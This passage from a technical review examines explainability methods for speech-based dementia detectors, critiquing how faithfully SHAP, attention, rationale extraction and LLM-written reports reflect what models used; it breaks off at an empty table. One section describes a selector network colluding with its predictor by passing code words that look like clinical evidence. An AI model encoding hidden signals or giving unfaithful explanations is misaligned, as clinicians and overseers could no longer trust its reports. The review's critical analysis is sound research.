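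The exact calculation needs the output for every combination of segments, so in practice SHAP is a family of shortcuts. Tree SHAP is exact and fast, but works only for models built from decision trees. Kernel SHAP works for any model by running the LIME fit with a different weight:

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

$M$ is the number of segments, $|z'|$ is the number present in the copy, and $\binom{M}{|z'|}$ is the number of different copies of that size. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty transcript, so the fit has to match those two exactly. With 20 utterances, a copy with only one removed or only one left weighs nearly 50,000 times as much as a copy with ten removed. LIME's weights favour copies that resemble the original, whereas Kernel SHAP gives near-empty transcripts as much weight as near-complete ones. A detector trained on whole descriptions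 may well behave erratically on near-empty transcripts.

Partition SHAP reduces the number of runs by grouping neighbouring tokens into nested blocks and dividing the total among large blocks before small ones. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde used it with a limit of 500 runs per transcript. All their experiments, including training and Integrated Gradients, took about two and a half hours on a laptop, so computing time is not a major obstacle for short picture descriptions.

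*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Neuroimaging of Alzheimer's Disease* warns that SHAP assumes independent features and can misallocate importance when they are correlated. The words "cookie" and "jar", for example, often occur together. A copy of the transcript that keeps one and drops the other contains a phrase few speakers would produce, and the model's response to that phrase affects both words' scores. Shapley values also depend on what replaces a removed word, and averaging does not correct for a poor choice of replacement.

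### From word pieces to utterances

Most of these methods start from tokens, and a clinician wants to see words or whole utterances. Someone has to combine the scores. Write $a_t$ for the score of token $t$ and $n_u$ for the number of tokens in utterance $u$. The two usual options are the sum and the mean:

$$A_u = \sum_{t \in u} a_t \qquad\qquad \bar{A}_u = \frac{A_u}{n_u}$$

Summing the scores makes more sense than averaging them when the pieces belong to a single word. If a tokenizer splits "overspilling" into three pieces with scores of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, the word contributed 0.4, and dividing by three would lower its score only because it is rare enough to need splitting. Smaili and colleagues rebuild whole words before they analyse the scores. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde discard continuation pieces of one or two characters but keep longer ones, so "ing" came second in their list of SHAP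 scores favouring dementia.

Choosing between the sum and the mean of the word scores is harder for utterances. Suppose a patient gives a fluent 20-word description in which each word scores 0.05, and then says "the thing there", with 0.2 for each word. The long utterance ranks higher by sum (1.0 against 0.6), but the short one ranks higher by mean (0.2 against 0.05). Sums keep the completeness of Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, but they favour long utterances because more words add to the total. Means overcorrect and favour short ones. If the scores contain random error, averaging over 25 words cuts it to a fifth, while a one-word utterance keeps all of it. Ranking by mean will therefore put many utterances like "okay" at the top, partly by chance.

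The same problem arises in rankings of words across patients. In Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde's SHAP results, "dry" has the highest mean score, 0.0448 over 12 occurrences. "And" has a mean of 0.0104 but occurs 240 times. Over the whole test set, "and" therefore contributed a total of about 2.5 towards dementia, compared with about 0.5 for "dry".

Positive and negative scores can also cancel when averaged. The Integrated Gradients scores for "cookies" average 0.11 with their signs and 0.30 without, so the word often had opposite effects in different places. Combining related words can nearly erase a score. "Dry" counted towards dementia and "drying" counted against it, but their combined average is less than 0.01. A clinician might reasonably conclude that the combined word is unimportant, or that either form is meaningful on its own, even though the difference between them may be little more than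 noise.

The sum of an utterance's token scores can differ from the score it gets when scored as a single unit. Suppose three passages raise the log-odds by 1.2, but only when all three are present. Scored separately, each gets 0.4. If the designer joins two of them into one segment before scoring, that segment and the third passage each get 0.6, although the two passages' separate scores add up to 0.8. Fixing the unit of display before computing the scores is therefore better, at least for LIME and SHAP, where using whole utterances also takes far fewer model runs.

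### What the methods have highlighted

Karlekar and colleagues published an early example for dementia, using gradient saliency. Their best network combined a convolutional layer, which picks up short word patterns, with a recurrent layer, which processes the words in order. It classified 84.9% of single utterances correctly from the words alone, and 91.1% with part-of-speech tags added. In one of the paper's three heat maps, which shows a correctly classified patient's utterance, the strongest colours were on "uh", "um" and an opening "and". In another, which shows a control's utterance, they were on "the", "that" and "is", and an "uh" was pale.

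They took the pale "uh" to show that most controls use fillers less heavily, but one utterance cannot show that. The third map showed a patient's utterance that the network misclassified. They attributed the error to the utterance's length and its many determiners (words like "the"), and noted that its repeated fillers pointed towards the correct classification. They could not have learned this from the heat map alone, because saliency does not show which classification a word favours, and the map colours only individual words, not the length of the utterance. They drew partly on a separate analysis that grouped utterances by the activity they produced in the network, in which short bursts of speech formed a cluster typical of patients.

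Smaili and colleagues, who are building an assistive robot for people with Alzheimer's disease, applied Integrated Gradients to far more speech. They trained a transformer on the 552 Cookie Theft descriptions in the Pitt corpus, with an AUC of 0.878, and calculated how much of the total attribution went to each kind of word. Ordinary content words took about 70% in both groups. The smaller categories differed:

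| Kind of token | Share of tokens, patients / controls | Share of attribution, patients / controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fillers ("uh", "um") | 6.38% / 5.04% | 4.15% / 2.49% |
| Marked pauses | 1.48% / 0.72% | 1.24% / 0.24% |
| Pronouns | 3.43% / 4.18% | 2.66% / 4.51% |

They argue that because attribution and frequency differ in the same direction, the model has learned genuine patterns of language. This argument is weak because a category with more tokens tends to receive more attribution whatever the model has learned. Better evidence is that, relative to their share of tokens, marked pauses received about two and a half times as much attribution in patients' transcripts as in controls', which frequency cannot explain. Even so, a transcriber who marked pauses more carefully for patients could have produced the same pattern. The pronoun results also conflict with the usual finding that people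 with dementia overuse pronouns.

Some words recur across studies. The SHAP display for SpeechCARE highlighted "curtains" in a healthy speaker's description and "something" in a patient's. In Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde's Integrated Gradients scores, "curtains" pushed the prediction away from dementia and "something" pushed it towards dementia. This is encouraging, because the studies used different models and methods, and a linguist would expect healthy speakers to use more specific words and patients to use vaguer ones. But these two words were picked from long lists that also included "quiet", "by" and "XX", a leftover of transcription. When Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde ran SHAP on their own model, the score for "cookies" had the opposite sign from its Integrated Gradients score.

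Ilias and Askounis (2021) introduced LIME to the field in *Explainable Identification of Dementia from Transcripts using Transformer Networks*. Their BERT model classified transcripts with 87.5% accuracy, and a more interpretable system built from siamese networks, which process two inputs with the same weights, reached 83.75%. To find language patterns that separate patients from controls, they used LIME alongside counts of each group's vocabulary and correlations between word types and diagnosis. *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline* (Shankar, Goh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ilias and Askounis ran LIME with 5,000 altered copies. The significance tests, correlations and vocabulary overlaps that the review lists for this study compare the two groups' language, but they don't check whether LIME's scores match what BERT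 used.

### SHAP's dominance and the shortage of checks

Shankar and colleagues searched six databases up to May 2025 and found only 13 studies that applied explanation methods to speech-based detection of cognitive decline. SHAP was the most common method, used in seven studies according to their text but eight according to their table of methods. Two studies used LIME, and three used attention weights, which come from inside the model. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease* is a review that also covers other kinds of patient data. It lists seven studies that used SHAP and six that used LIME, and includes no work on explainability from before 2021.

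Much of this SHAP work scores measurements of a recording rather than passages in its transcript. Researchers usually reduce each recording to a table of measurements, train a random forest or similar model on the table, and score each measurement. In one of the reviewed studies, Heitz and colleagues trained both BERT and a random forest on ADReSS, but applied SHAP to the forest. Average word length and a measure of vocabulary diversity were among the forest's most stable features, and neither corresponds to a place in the transcript. A score for the proportion of pronouns is easier to display, since software can colour every pronoun, but it would colour a "he" that clearly refers to the boy as strongly as a "she" that could refer to anyone. Clinicians can neither hear nor interpret some sound measurements, such as Shankar and colleagues' example of "MFCC coefficient 7", one of a set of numbers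 describing the spectrum of a sound.

The 13 studies repeatedly report longer and more frequent pauses, slower speech, a smaller vocabulary and more pronouns. Shankar and colleagues treat this agreement as evidence that the signs are real. They also report that six of the studies used ADReSS or its successor ADReSSo, most of them with the same 156 people, so much of the agreement comes from reanalysing the same recordings. Even if all these signs are real, a given highlight may not show why a model flagged a particular patient.

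Of the 13 studies in the review, five formally evaluated their explanations, and only one measured faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used. Three checked whether importance scores stayed stable when they trained the model on different parts of the data, and found correlations between 0.65 and 0.82. Experts reviewed the explanations in three studies, and no study reported results from real-world use. The average ratings in the review, 3.96 out of 5 for interpretability and 3.85 for clinical relevance, come from medical professionals who judged a system that draws on published literature to write its explanations. Such ratings measure plausibility, or how right an explanation looks to a reader, and an explanation can look right without being faithful to the model.

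## Models that weight or select passages as they predict

Some researchers try to make explanations more faithful by building networks that weight each word, or select a few passages, as they predict. The display shows these weights or selections. They are part of the calculation, but they may still not explain its result.

### Attention weights

The most common built-in weight is attention. The network turns each token $t$ into a vector $h_t$ and gives it a score $u_t$, using a small formula that it learns in training. A softmax converts the scores into weights, and the weights produce an average vector $c$:

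$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{u_t}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}} \qquad\qquad c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

In the simplest design, the last layer multiplies $c$ by a list of learned numbers $\theta$ to get the log-odds:

$$f(x) = \theta \cdot c = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)$$

The log-odds are therefore a weighted average of the log-odds each token's vector would give by itself. The weight $\alpha_t$ is one of two factors in each term and, like gradient saliency, does not show which diagnosis a word favours.

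The weights are also relative, because they always add up to one. If three utterances score 0, 1 and 1, their weights are 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42. If the patient then says something else that scores 1, the second utterance's weight drops to 0.30, although its score is still 1. Colours in a long transcript are therefore not comparable with those in a short one.

Hierarchical attention applies the same formula in stages. *Interpretable Hierarchical Deep Learning Model for Noninvasive Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Zokaeinikoo, Kazemian and Mitra, 2023) uses three stages to process descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture, which each person gave at up to five yearly visits. The first stage weights the words and averages them into a vector for the sentence. The second does the same with sentences to form a vector for the transcript, and the third combines the transcripts into a vector for the person.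 Multiplying the weights gives a passage's share of the whole. One healthy speaker's sentence about the overflowing sink had a weight of 0.13 in a transcript with a weight of 0.41, so its share was about 5%.

The model computes weights twice at each stage. The first set produces a summary $s$ of the sentence. The model attaches $s$ to the vector $x_k$ of every word and then computes a second set, which the display shows. In the published equations, the score behind the second weight splits into two parts:

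$$w \cdot \tanh([s, x_k]) = w_s \cdot \tanh(s) + w_x \cdot \tanh(x_k)$$

The first part is the same for every word in the sentence, so the softmax cancels it. The remaining part depends only on $x_k$, a fixed vector that the model looks up for each word. "Thing" would therefore have the same advantage over "the" whether or not a listener could tell what the thing was. The prediction still depends on context, because $s$ stays in the averaged vector, but the colours would not show this. A more general equation earlier in the paper gives each word its own summary, which would avoid the problem. The actual program may therefore behave differently.

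Zokaeinikoo and colleagues report 96% accuracy in cross-validation and support the highlights with examples that look right. They list ten high-weight sentences from each group and note that the patients' sentences contain more repetitions, revisions and pauses. But the patients' list starts with a detailed and accurate account of a woman standing in a puddle. The sentence weights in that list range from 0.07 to 0.10, while equal weighting would give each sentence in a transcript of average length about 0.07. They also class the highlighted word "youngster" as irrelevant to the picture, although the picture shows a boy.

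The weights on visits are even harder to interpret. The mean weight on first transcripts was 0.24 for patients and 0.37 for healthy people, while on fifth transcripts it was 0.17 and 0.10. Zokaeinikoo and colleagues suggest that later transcripts matter more for patients because the disease progresses, though they caution that few people had five visits (only three patients did).

Of the 194 patients, 117 had just one transcript. If the model ignored the empty slots, each of those patients would have a weight of 1 on that transcript, and the mean for all patients would be at least 0.60. Either the published average leaves these people out, or the model gives much of its weight to visits that never took place. The number of visits also gives information about the diagnosis, since three-quarters of the healthy group had a second transcript and only 40% of the patients did. A version of the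 model that read only the latest transcript scored 72% on the full dataset, compared with 66% for always answering "Alzheimer's".

### The dispute over whether attention explains

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights should count as reasons for a prediction only if they agree with other measures of importance and different weights would lead to different predictions. They tested this on film reviews, news, question answering and two medical tasks, including recognising diabetes from a hospital discharge summary.

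To measure agreement, they compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the diabetes task, attention and gradients had a $\tau$ of 0.38 to 0.47, which means they agreed on about 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For one set of news postings, $\tau$ was about 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

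For the second test, they kept the trained network fixed and changed only the weights on the words. In one negative film review, most of the weight was on "waste". They found another set of weights that moved it to "was" and left the output at 0.01, so a reader shown that set would have attributed the same output to a different word. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

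The formula for $f(x)$ suggests how this can happen. These networks were recurrent, so each token's vector also contains information from the words around it. If the vectors of three tokens would, on their own, give log-odds of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, any set of weights gives a result between 1.9 and 2.1. Jain and Wallace also tried a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours, in which attention agreed much better with gradients ($\tau$ of 0.68 on the diabetes task).

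Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's results on agreement but not their argument from alternative weights. The network had learned its attention formula together with its other layers, but Jain and Wallace ignored that connection and searched for new weights separately for each text. Their search therefore does not show that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought it too strict to demand a unique explanation, because a yes-or-no output is a single number that can be reached in many ways from the 179 words of an average film review.

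They then proposed their own tests. One made all the attention weights equal. This hardly hurt performance on the two news tasks, so attention could not explain much there, but it lowered F1 from 0.78 to 0.71 on the diabetes task. In another test, they gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this network had an F1 of 0.40 with equal weights and 0.75 with the original model's attention weights. They also trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions with different weights. Weights from such a model gave the simple network an F1 of only 0.50 on the diabetes task, but on the anaemia task the imitation's weights worked as well as the original's (both about 0.93).

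These results show that attention can pick out words useful for diagnosis. They are weaker evidence of which words drove a particular model's output for a particular patient, because two models can depend on different words.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side and notes that both original positions rest mainly on experiments. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, reject the formal arguments against attention. They isolate the effective part of the weights and report that it gives minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for the output in tasks that require context. Even if they are right, this defends a processed version of attention, and most displays show the raw weights. With transformers, a designer also has to choose which weights to show or how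 to combine them, since the standard BERT model has 12 layers with 12 sets of weights each. Anyone who shows attention to a doctor should therefore check it by removing words, just as with a post hoc score.

### Passing on only part of the transcript

Attention gives every word at least a little weight, so an uncoloured word may still affect the result. In 2016 Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed a stricter design, rationale extraction, and tried it on beer reviews. It uses two networks. A selector reads the whole text and marks each token with $m_t = 1$ (keep) or $m_t = 0$ (drop). A predictor receives only the kept tokens and produces the output. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

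$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda_1 \sum_t m_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |m_t - m_{t-1}|$$

The first penalty keeps the selection short. The second counts the switches between kept and dropped words, so it favours whole phrases over scattered words. A keep-or-drop choice has no gradient, so the original method samples many selections and reinforces those that led to accurate predictions.

If the selector keeps the same text from two patients' transcripts, the model is guaranteed to give the same output for both, whatever else the patients said. A dropped sentence can affect the diagnosis only by changing what the selector keeps. However, some of the kept words may have had no effect on the diagnosis.

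The selector processes the whole transcript, so it can signal a diagnosis through its choice of words instead of selecting evidence for it. Suppose it classifies a patient as probably having dementia. It could then pass on only the word "and" for every such patient and "the" for everyone else. Nearly all transcripts contain both words, and the predictor would soon learn the code. The system would be accurate, its highlights would be short, and the predictor would have used only the highlighted words, but "and" is not evidence of dementia. The length penalty does not prevent this, because the choice of one word out of 110 is enough to convey a yes or no.

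A selector could classify a speaker from repetition across the whole description, then pass the predictor the word "something" for patients and "curtains" for healthy people. Many speakers say both words, so the selector could often choose either one to signal its classification. A clinician would notice if the highlighted word were always "and", but she would probably not notice this pattern, because the highlights would look like good clinical evidence.

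Yu and colleagues described this kind of collusion in 2019. Their remedy adds a third network that tries to predict the label from the dropped text, and penalises the selector when that network succeeds. This discourages the selector from passing on a code word while dropping the real evidence. The method suits symptoms that appear in a few phrases, but a narrow vocabulary shows throughout a transcript, so the selector would have to keep almost all of the text to leave no trace of it in the dropped part.

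### Scoring windows of a long recording

A recording isn't already divided into words, so systems that work on sound usually cut it into windows, score each one and pool the scores. In the convolutional network of Xue and colleagues, each score covers about two and a half minutes of a Framingham examination, and the unweighted average of the scores determines the output. Each window therefore contributes its score divided by the number of windows, and no separate attribution method is needed. However, the windows' boundaries are not sharp, because the network's filters also take in sound from just outside each window.

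Xue and colleagues used transcripts to find out which test was under way in each window. For patients whom the model classed correctly, they report how much of each test's time had a positive dementia score. They ranked the tests by this figure and took a high value as a possible sign that the patient's voice during the test had influenced the model. For healthy people classed correctly, they report the share of time without a positive score. Subtracting that from 100% allows a direct comparison:

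| Test | Time scored towards dementia, patients | Time scored towards dementia, healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Word-pair recognition | 88% | 68% |
| Boston Naming Test | 82% | 70% |
| Repeating digits forwards | 78% | 84% |
| Finger tapping | 71% | 53% |
| Cookie Theft description | 64% | 35% |
| Story memory, multiple choice | 57% | 13% |

Repeating digits ranks near the top for patients, but it scored towards dementia even more often in healthy people. The story-memory test ranks far lower but separates the groups much better. One likely reason is that the network gives each window a score for dementia and a score against it, and its decision depends on the difference. The map shows only the score for dementia, so a positive value does not mean that the window favoured dementia overall. The result for finger tapping is particularly odd because the task requires almost no speech, though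 only 11 of the patients' recordings included it.

Averaging lets a short telling passage disappear among an hour of routine answers. Wang, Bhati and colleagues (2025), in *Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests with State Space Models*, deal with this by selecting windows. Their system, Demenba, classifies segments of up to six minutes, keeps the $k$ segments with the most confident predictions, and averages those:

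$$p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{n \in \text{top } k} p_n$$

Suppose an hour gives ten segments, seven with a dementia probability of 0.45 and three with 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. All ten average 0.59, but the top three average 0.90. Confidence in either direction counts, so Demenba also keeps a segment it considers clearly healthy. As in rationale extraction, segments have no effect once dropped. Here the dropped segments cannot pass on a hidden verdict, because Demenba scores each segment separately and selects by a fixed rule.

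Demenba's audio model had an AUC of 0.87 on a test set of only 20 recordings, and 0.81 on a separate set of 92. Shorter segments would make the highlights more precise and easier to check, but the model needs several minutes of conversation to do well. When the task was to separate impaired from healthy people, lengthening the segments from 30 seconds to three minutes raised the AUC by 8 to 17 points, and extending them to six minutes added only one or two more.

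*Multi-modal data analysis for early detection of alzheimer's disease and related dementias* (Wang, Glass and colleagues, 2025) describes the selection step as highlighting the most informative segments. A neurologist who replayed one of these segments would hear up to six minutes of conversation, including the examiner's instructions, the patient's answers, coughs and pauses. She might well notice that the patient sounds slow, but she couldn't tell whether that or something else raised the score. It may not even have been the patient's speech, since a version of Demenba trained on the examiner's turns alone did almost as well as one trained on the patient's.

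With text, a clinician can point to a word and ask what happens to the prediction without it. Words have clear boundaries, and a reader can say why "the thing there" is vague. An acoustic cue is harder to examine because it may be a slight change in rhythm or tone spread over several minutes, with no everyday name and no clear edges. The network built by Xue and colleagues receives 13 numbers for every hundredth of a second, or nearly 200,000 for one window. Xue and colleagues leave the clinical meaning of the high-scoring windows to future work.

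### Tracing a prediction back to speech markers

Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Speech-Finder*, go further into the network and try to trace its predictions back to signs of Alzheimer's disease. They first train BERT or GPT-2, an older language model, to classify transcripts from the Pitt corpus. They then add random noise to words that earlier research had linked to the disease, which changes the predicted probability. Next they restore one internal value $h$ at a time to what it was before the noise, and measure its effect:

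$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = p(\text{noise, with } h \text{ restored}) - p(\text{noise})$$

Values with a large effect count as the network's key neurons. The method then works backwards, layer by layer, and gives each position $i$ in layer $l$ a score:

$$s_i^{\,l} = \sum_k W_{i,k}^{\,l}\left(\mathrm{IE}(h_k^{\,l+1}) + s_k^{\,l+1}\right)$$

The sum runs over the key neurons $k$ in the next layer, and $W$ measures how strongly the two layers connect. Li and colleagues suggest using attention weights for $W$, so the dispute over attention applies here too. Averaging the scores over all transcripts ranks words for the model as a whole but does not give an explanation for one patient.

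The top ten words are "dishes", "water", "cookie", "cookies", "washing", "see", "getting", "trying", "running" and "mm". The method chose its neurons by perturbing a list of 28 known words that already included "dishes", "water", "cookie" and "washing", although Li and colleagues present it as a way to discover new markers. A second analysis ranked descriptions such as "repetition of words/phrases" and "inconsistent use of pronouns", which the language model GPT-4o had written when Li and colleagues asked it for possible signs of cognitive impairment. Both signs were already familiar.

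Their main evidence is a gain in accuracy. They had GPT-4o write new training transcripts that included the top markers, retrained the classifier on the enlarged set, and did the same with markers from SHAP and Integrated Gradients. With GPT-2, accuracy was 78.2% on the original transcripts, 82.1% with SHAP's markers and 85.6% with their own. The test set was a tenth of 390 recordings, so the lead over SHAP is between one and two recordings. They report $p = 0.03$ over five runs, which is the lowest one-sided value the test can give with five pairs and shows only that their method was ahead in all five runs. They also split the data by recording rather than by person, although some people had made several recordings, and this probably inflates all the accuracies.

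Even a better training set would not show that the original classifier relied on these words. SHAP's top words included "breakfast", "garden" and "counterspace", which are hard to fit naturally into a description of the Cookie Theft picture, whereas the second list's "dishes" and "water" belong in almost any description of it. GPT-4o may therefore have written more realistic transcripts with the second list. A more direct test would mask each method's top words in real transcripts and compare how far the classifier's predictions fall.

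## Turning highlights into written explanations

Coloured words show a clinician what raised the estimate of dementia, but not why those words might be signs of it. If a display marks "something" and "what's he getting down?", a neurologist may recognise a patient struggling for words, while a family doctor may see only ordinary speech. Haghbin and colleagues object that SHAP, the method behind their own highlights, scores words without connecting them to a failing mental process. Clinicians want that connection explained in plain language, so the team has a large language model, a program trained to produce text, write a report based on the scores.

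### From scores to a report

The pipeline runs one language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct, four times with different instructions. Each time, the model also receives the transcript and the detector's prediction.

1. **SHAP scores.** The model receives every word with its score and relates the influential ones to six categories: lexical richness, syntactic complexity, disfluency and repetition, semantic coherence, spatial reasoning, and executive function (planning and self-control). The instructions include a clinical description of each category.
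2. **Linguistic features.** The model interprets measurements such as the type-token ratio (different words divided by total words), the average length of utterances and the frequency of pauses.
3. **Merging.** The model compares its two earlier interpretations and combines the evidence on which they agree.
4. **Report.** The model picks the four most diagnostic categories and writes short bullet points about each.

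For one healthy speaker, the pipeline treated "You can see the outside of the home through the window" as a sign of intact spatial reasoning.

With linguistic features added, the report describes the patient's speech as well as what drove the detector's output. A separate program calculates the type-token ratio for the report, and SpeechCARE, the detector, never receives it. A remark about narrow vocabulary may therefore be true of the patient without explaining the detector's output. The remark may also be poorly founded, because Haghbin and colleagues give an example reference range of 0 to 1, which includes every possible ratio and so cannot show whether a patient's is low. Merging the different kinds of evidence could also hide a conflict between them. If "uh" lowered the detector's estimate while the pause measurements suggested dementia, a summary of the points of agreement might leave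 this out, although a clinician would want to know.

### What the physicians' approval means

Two primary care physicians reviewed reports on 70 English recordings, balanced by diagnosis, age, sex and education. They did not know the detector's prediction, the true diagnosis or each other's ratings. Haghbin and colleagues conclude that the reports closely matched each patient's language, and give 98% agreement with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

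$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

With these figures, chance agreement ($p_e$) is about 0.87, which is possible only when nearly all the ratings are the same. If each rating was a yes or a no, about 93% must have been the same answer, presumably approval. Haghbin and colleagues don't make clear whose agreement this was. They first write that the physicians agreed on 98% of cases, then refer to high agreement between the physicians and the reports. The blinding was also weaker than it sounds, because a report that lists four impairments makes the prediction easy to guess.

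A more serious limitation is that the detector had classified all 70 patients correctly, so the study could not show whether the reports help anyone notice an error. For a misclassified patient, the language model would receive the wrong prediction and might write an equally convincing report that readers would be wrong to approve.

Five other clinicians, three in primary care and two neurologists, tried the interface while thinking aloud. They rated it 82 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire that measures how easy a tool is to use but not whether its reports are correct.

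### Three links that can break

A written explanation depends on three things. The scores must reflect what the detector used, which researchers can test by deleting the highlighted words. The prose must state the scores correctly, and the reader must understand the prose and trust it the right amount. Physicians' approval cannot show that the prose states the scores correctly, because a report that misstates them may still describe the patient well.

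Most research on the link between highlights and written explanations comes from outside medicine. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, noted that earlier surveys had asked which explanations people preferred, not whether the explanations were accurate. They proposed an automatic check in which a second language model extracts three claims about each factor from the prose: its rank in importance, its sign (whether it raised or lowered the output) and its value. Software then calculates the share of claims that match the SHAP table.

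The language model also adds reasons from general knowledge, and a SHAP table can't confirm these assumptions. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect bad assumptions with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a sentence is according to a language model. "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". For dementia detectors, this test could penalise accurate reports that sound wrong, such as a report that "uh" pushed the prediction slightly away from dementia, as it did in Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde's detector.

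A language model may base its explanation on patterns learned in training instead of on the scores. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, education and jobs from SHAP scores. Certain values in a person's record triggered plausible but false statements. The equivalent error in a dementia report would be to present a hesitation as evidence of disease when its score counted against disease. Haghbin and colleagues' pipeline might make this error more likely, because its instructions give the language model both the prediction and a description of typical symptoms.

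Van den Bulck and colleagues also found that giving the models a person's protected attributes, such as sex, age or race, could lead to shorter or more negative explanations for groups that have historically faced discrimination. Withholding the attributes removed most of this effect. They point out that an explanation may need the patient's age or sex to make sense, so withholding them may be impractical in medicine.

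*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) proposes a system that compares the rank, sign and values in the prose with the SHAP table and prompts the writing model to correct any mismatches. Once none remain, the system reports that the narrative is "100% faithful to the SHAP table". This means only that the prose matches the table, which may still misrepresent the model. Haghbin and colleagues report no such check of their own pipeline. Their reports would be harder to check because they turn word scores into judgements about categories such as executive function, which has no row in any SHAP table.

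Prose seems easier to understand than scores. In *NEURON* (2026), a study of a clinical explanation system, written narratives scored 0.793 for sensemaking, compared with 0.270 for SHAP output. The narratives also covered 94% of the total SHAP weight. But coverage shows only that a narrative mentions the important factors, and it could still misstate whether some of them counted for or against the prediction.

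### Systems that classify and explain

Cui and colleagues use one network for both diagnosis and explanation. Their best system adapts Kimi-Audio, a language model that takes in sound directly, to produce two outputs. One is the probability of each diagnosis, which the network calculates from its internal state at the end of the input. The other is a generated explanation. The two outputs share most of the network, but the probabilities do not depend on any word of the explanation.

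Kimi-Audio learned to write explanations by imitating those of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a general-purpose model. Gemini received each recording with its label and explained why the speaker belonged in that category, which produced 1,393 training texts. When Gemini had to classify recordings itself, given two examples per category, it was right 64% of the time on the merged ADReSS data and 39% on a Mandarin set with three categories. It could write justifications for diagnoses that it often failed to make. Kimi-Audio's explanations may likewise reflect what Gemini usually writes about impaired speech rather than what determined Kimi-Audio's own classification.

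Learning to explain raised Kimi-Audio's average accuracy from 62.2% to 66.6%, but a second network, SALMONN, gained only 0.2 points. Cui and colleagues suggest that the explanations direct the network towards relevant features of speech. Even if they do, a higher average accuracy does not show that the explanation for one patient matches the reasons for that patient's classification.

Five neurologists rated explanations for 327 test samples on a scale of 1 to 5, with one neurologist per sample. The averages were 4.36 for clinical relevance and 4.71 for "evidence faithfulness", which means that the recording supports the statements. A true remark about a patient's pauses would score well even if the pauses had no effect on the network's output. The neurologists also corrected Gemini's training texts where necessary, but they changed little, and the original and corrected versions had a similarity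 score of 0.952. This score can overstate how much the neurologists agreed with the texts, because every text that a busy reviewer leaves alone counts as perfect agreement.

This evaluation did include misclassified patients, whose explanations scored lower for relevance. Cui and colleagues therefore suggest that a poor explanation could warn a clinician to look again. In one example, a patient in the dementia group mistook the boy on the stool in the Cookie Theft picture for the grandmother handing something to the son. The explanation described this as rich content and labelled the patient healthy. Anyone looking at the picture could spot the mistake. In another, the system classed a healthy speaker as mildly impaired and cited everyday phrases such as "that's it". These results are encouraging, but the neurologists only scored the explanations and did not have to decide whether the classification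 was wrong.

*NeuroXVocal* (Ntampakis, Diamantaras and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with separate parts for classifying and explaining. The classifier combines sound measurements, a speech network and the transcript, and correctly classified 68 of the 71 test speakers in ADReSSo. A language model, FLAN-T5-XL, writes the explanation. It receives the predicted class, the patient's features and transcript, and five relevant passages retrieved from ten publications, but no attribution scores. The explanation therefore uses the literature to support the diagnosis but contains no information about how the classifier reached it. A different classifier that gave the same answer would lead to the same explanation, apart from random variation in the writing.

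Medical experts rated the explanations for 20 patients at 3.63 out of 5 for confidence and 2.38 for potential to mislead, where 1 means not misleading and 5 means highly misleading. Ntampakis and colleagues interpret the 2.38 as minimal risk, but it is about a third of the way up the scale, which seems high for a tool meant to support diagnosis.

Another design uses the explanation as an input to the prediction. In *Advancing Alzheimer Disease Prediction With Large Language Model–Based Linguistic Feature Analysis*, Hsu, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 score each transcript from 1 to 7 for readability, fluency, detail and relevant keywords, and give reasons. A second program turned the transcript and GPT-4's explanation into vectors, and a small network classified the patient from both. F1 was 77.4% with the transcript alone, 57.7% with the explanation alone and 91.5% with both, so the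 explanation affects the output.

Even so, the classifier may not use the explanation as a reader would. GPT-4's scores differed between patients and healthy people by 1.1 to 1.2 standard deviations, so a cut-off on any one score should classify roughly 71% of speakers correctly. The network that received only the explanation's vector classified 58% correctly, so it evidently missed much of what a clinician could read directly from the text. Two neurologists preferred these explanations to those of an earlier system in 89 of 108 judgements, but Hsu and colleagues included only the 54 cases that both systems had classified correctly.

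### Whether a fluent report adds information

In Haghbin and colleagues' pipeline, the only information the writing model gets about how the detector behaved is the prediction and the SHAP scores. Everything else in the report comes from the transcript, the separate measurements or the writing model's general knowledge. This material makes the report seem more informative than a few coloured words, and it may help a doctor assess the patient, but it adds nothing about why the detector gave its answer.

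A model that explains its own answer might do better, since the same network produces the answer and the explanation. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues examined whether multimodal language models, which process sound as well as text, need written reasoning to classify dementia. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to write a rationale followed by a diagnosis. They also trained a small classifier on the network's internal activations, with and without a rationale. The data came from ADReSS and from LEADS, a study of early-onset Alzheimer's disease with more than 300 participants. The table gives the AUC, in percent, for separating impaired from healthy speakers.

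| Source of the diagnosis | ADReSS | LEADS |
|---|---|---|
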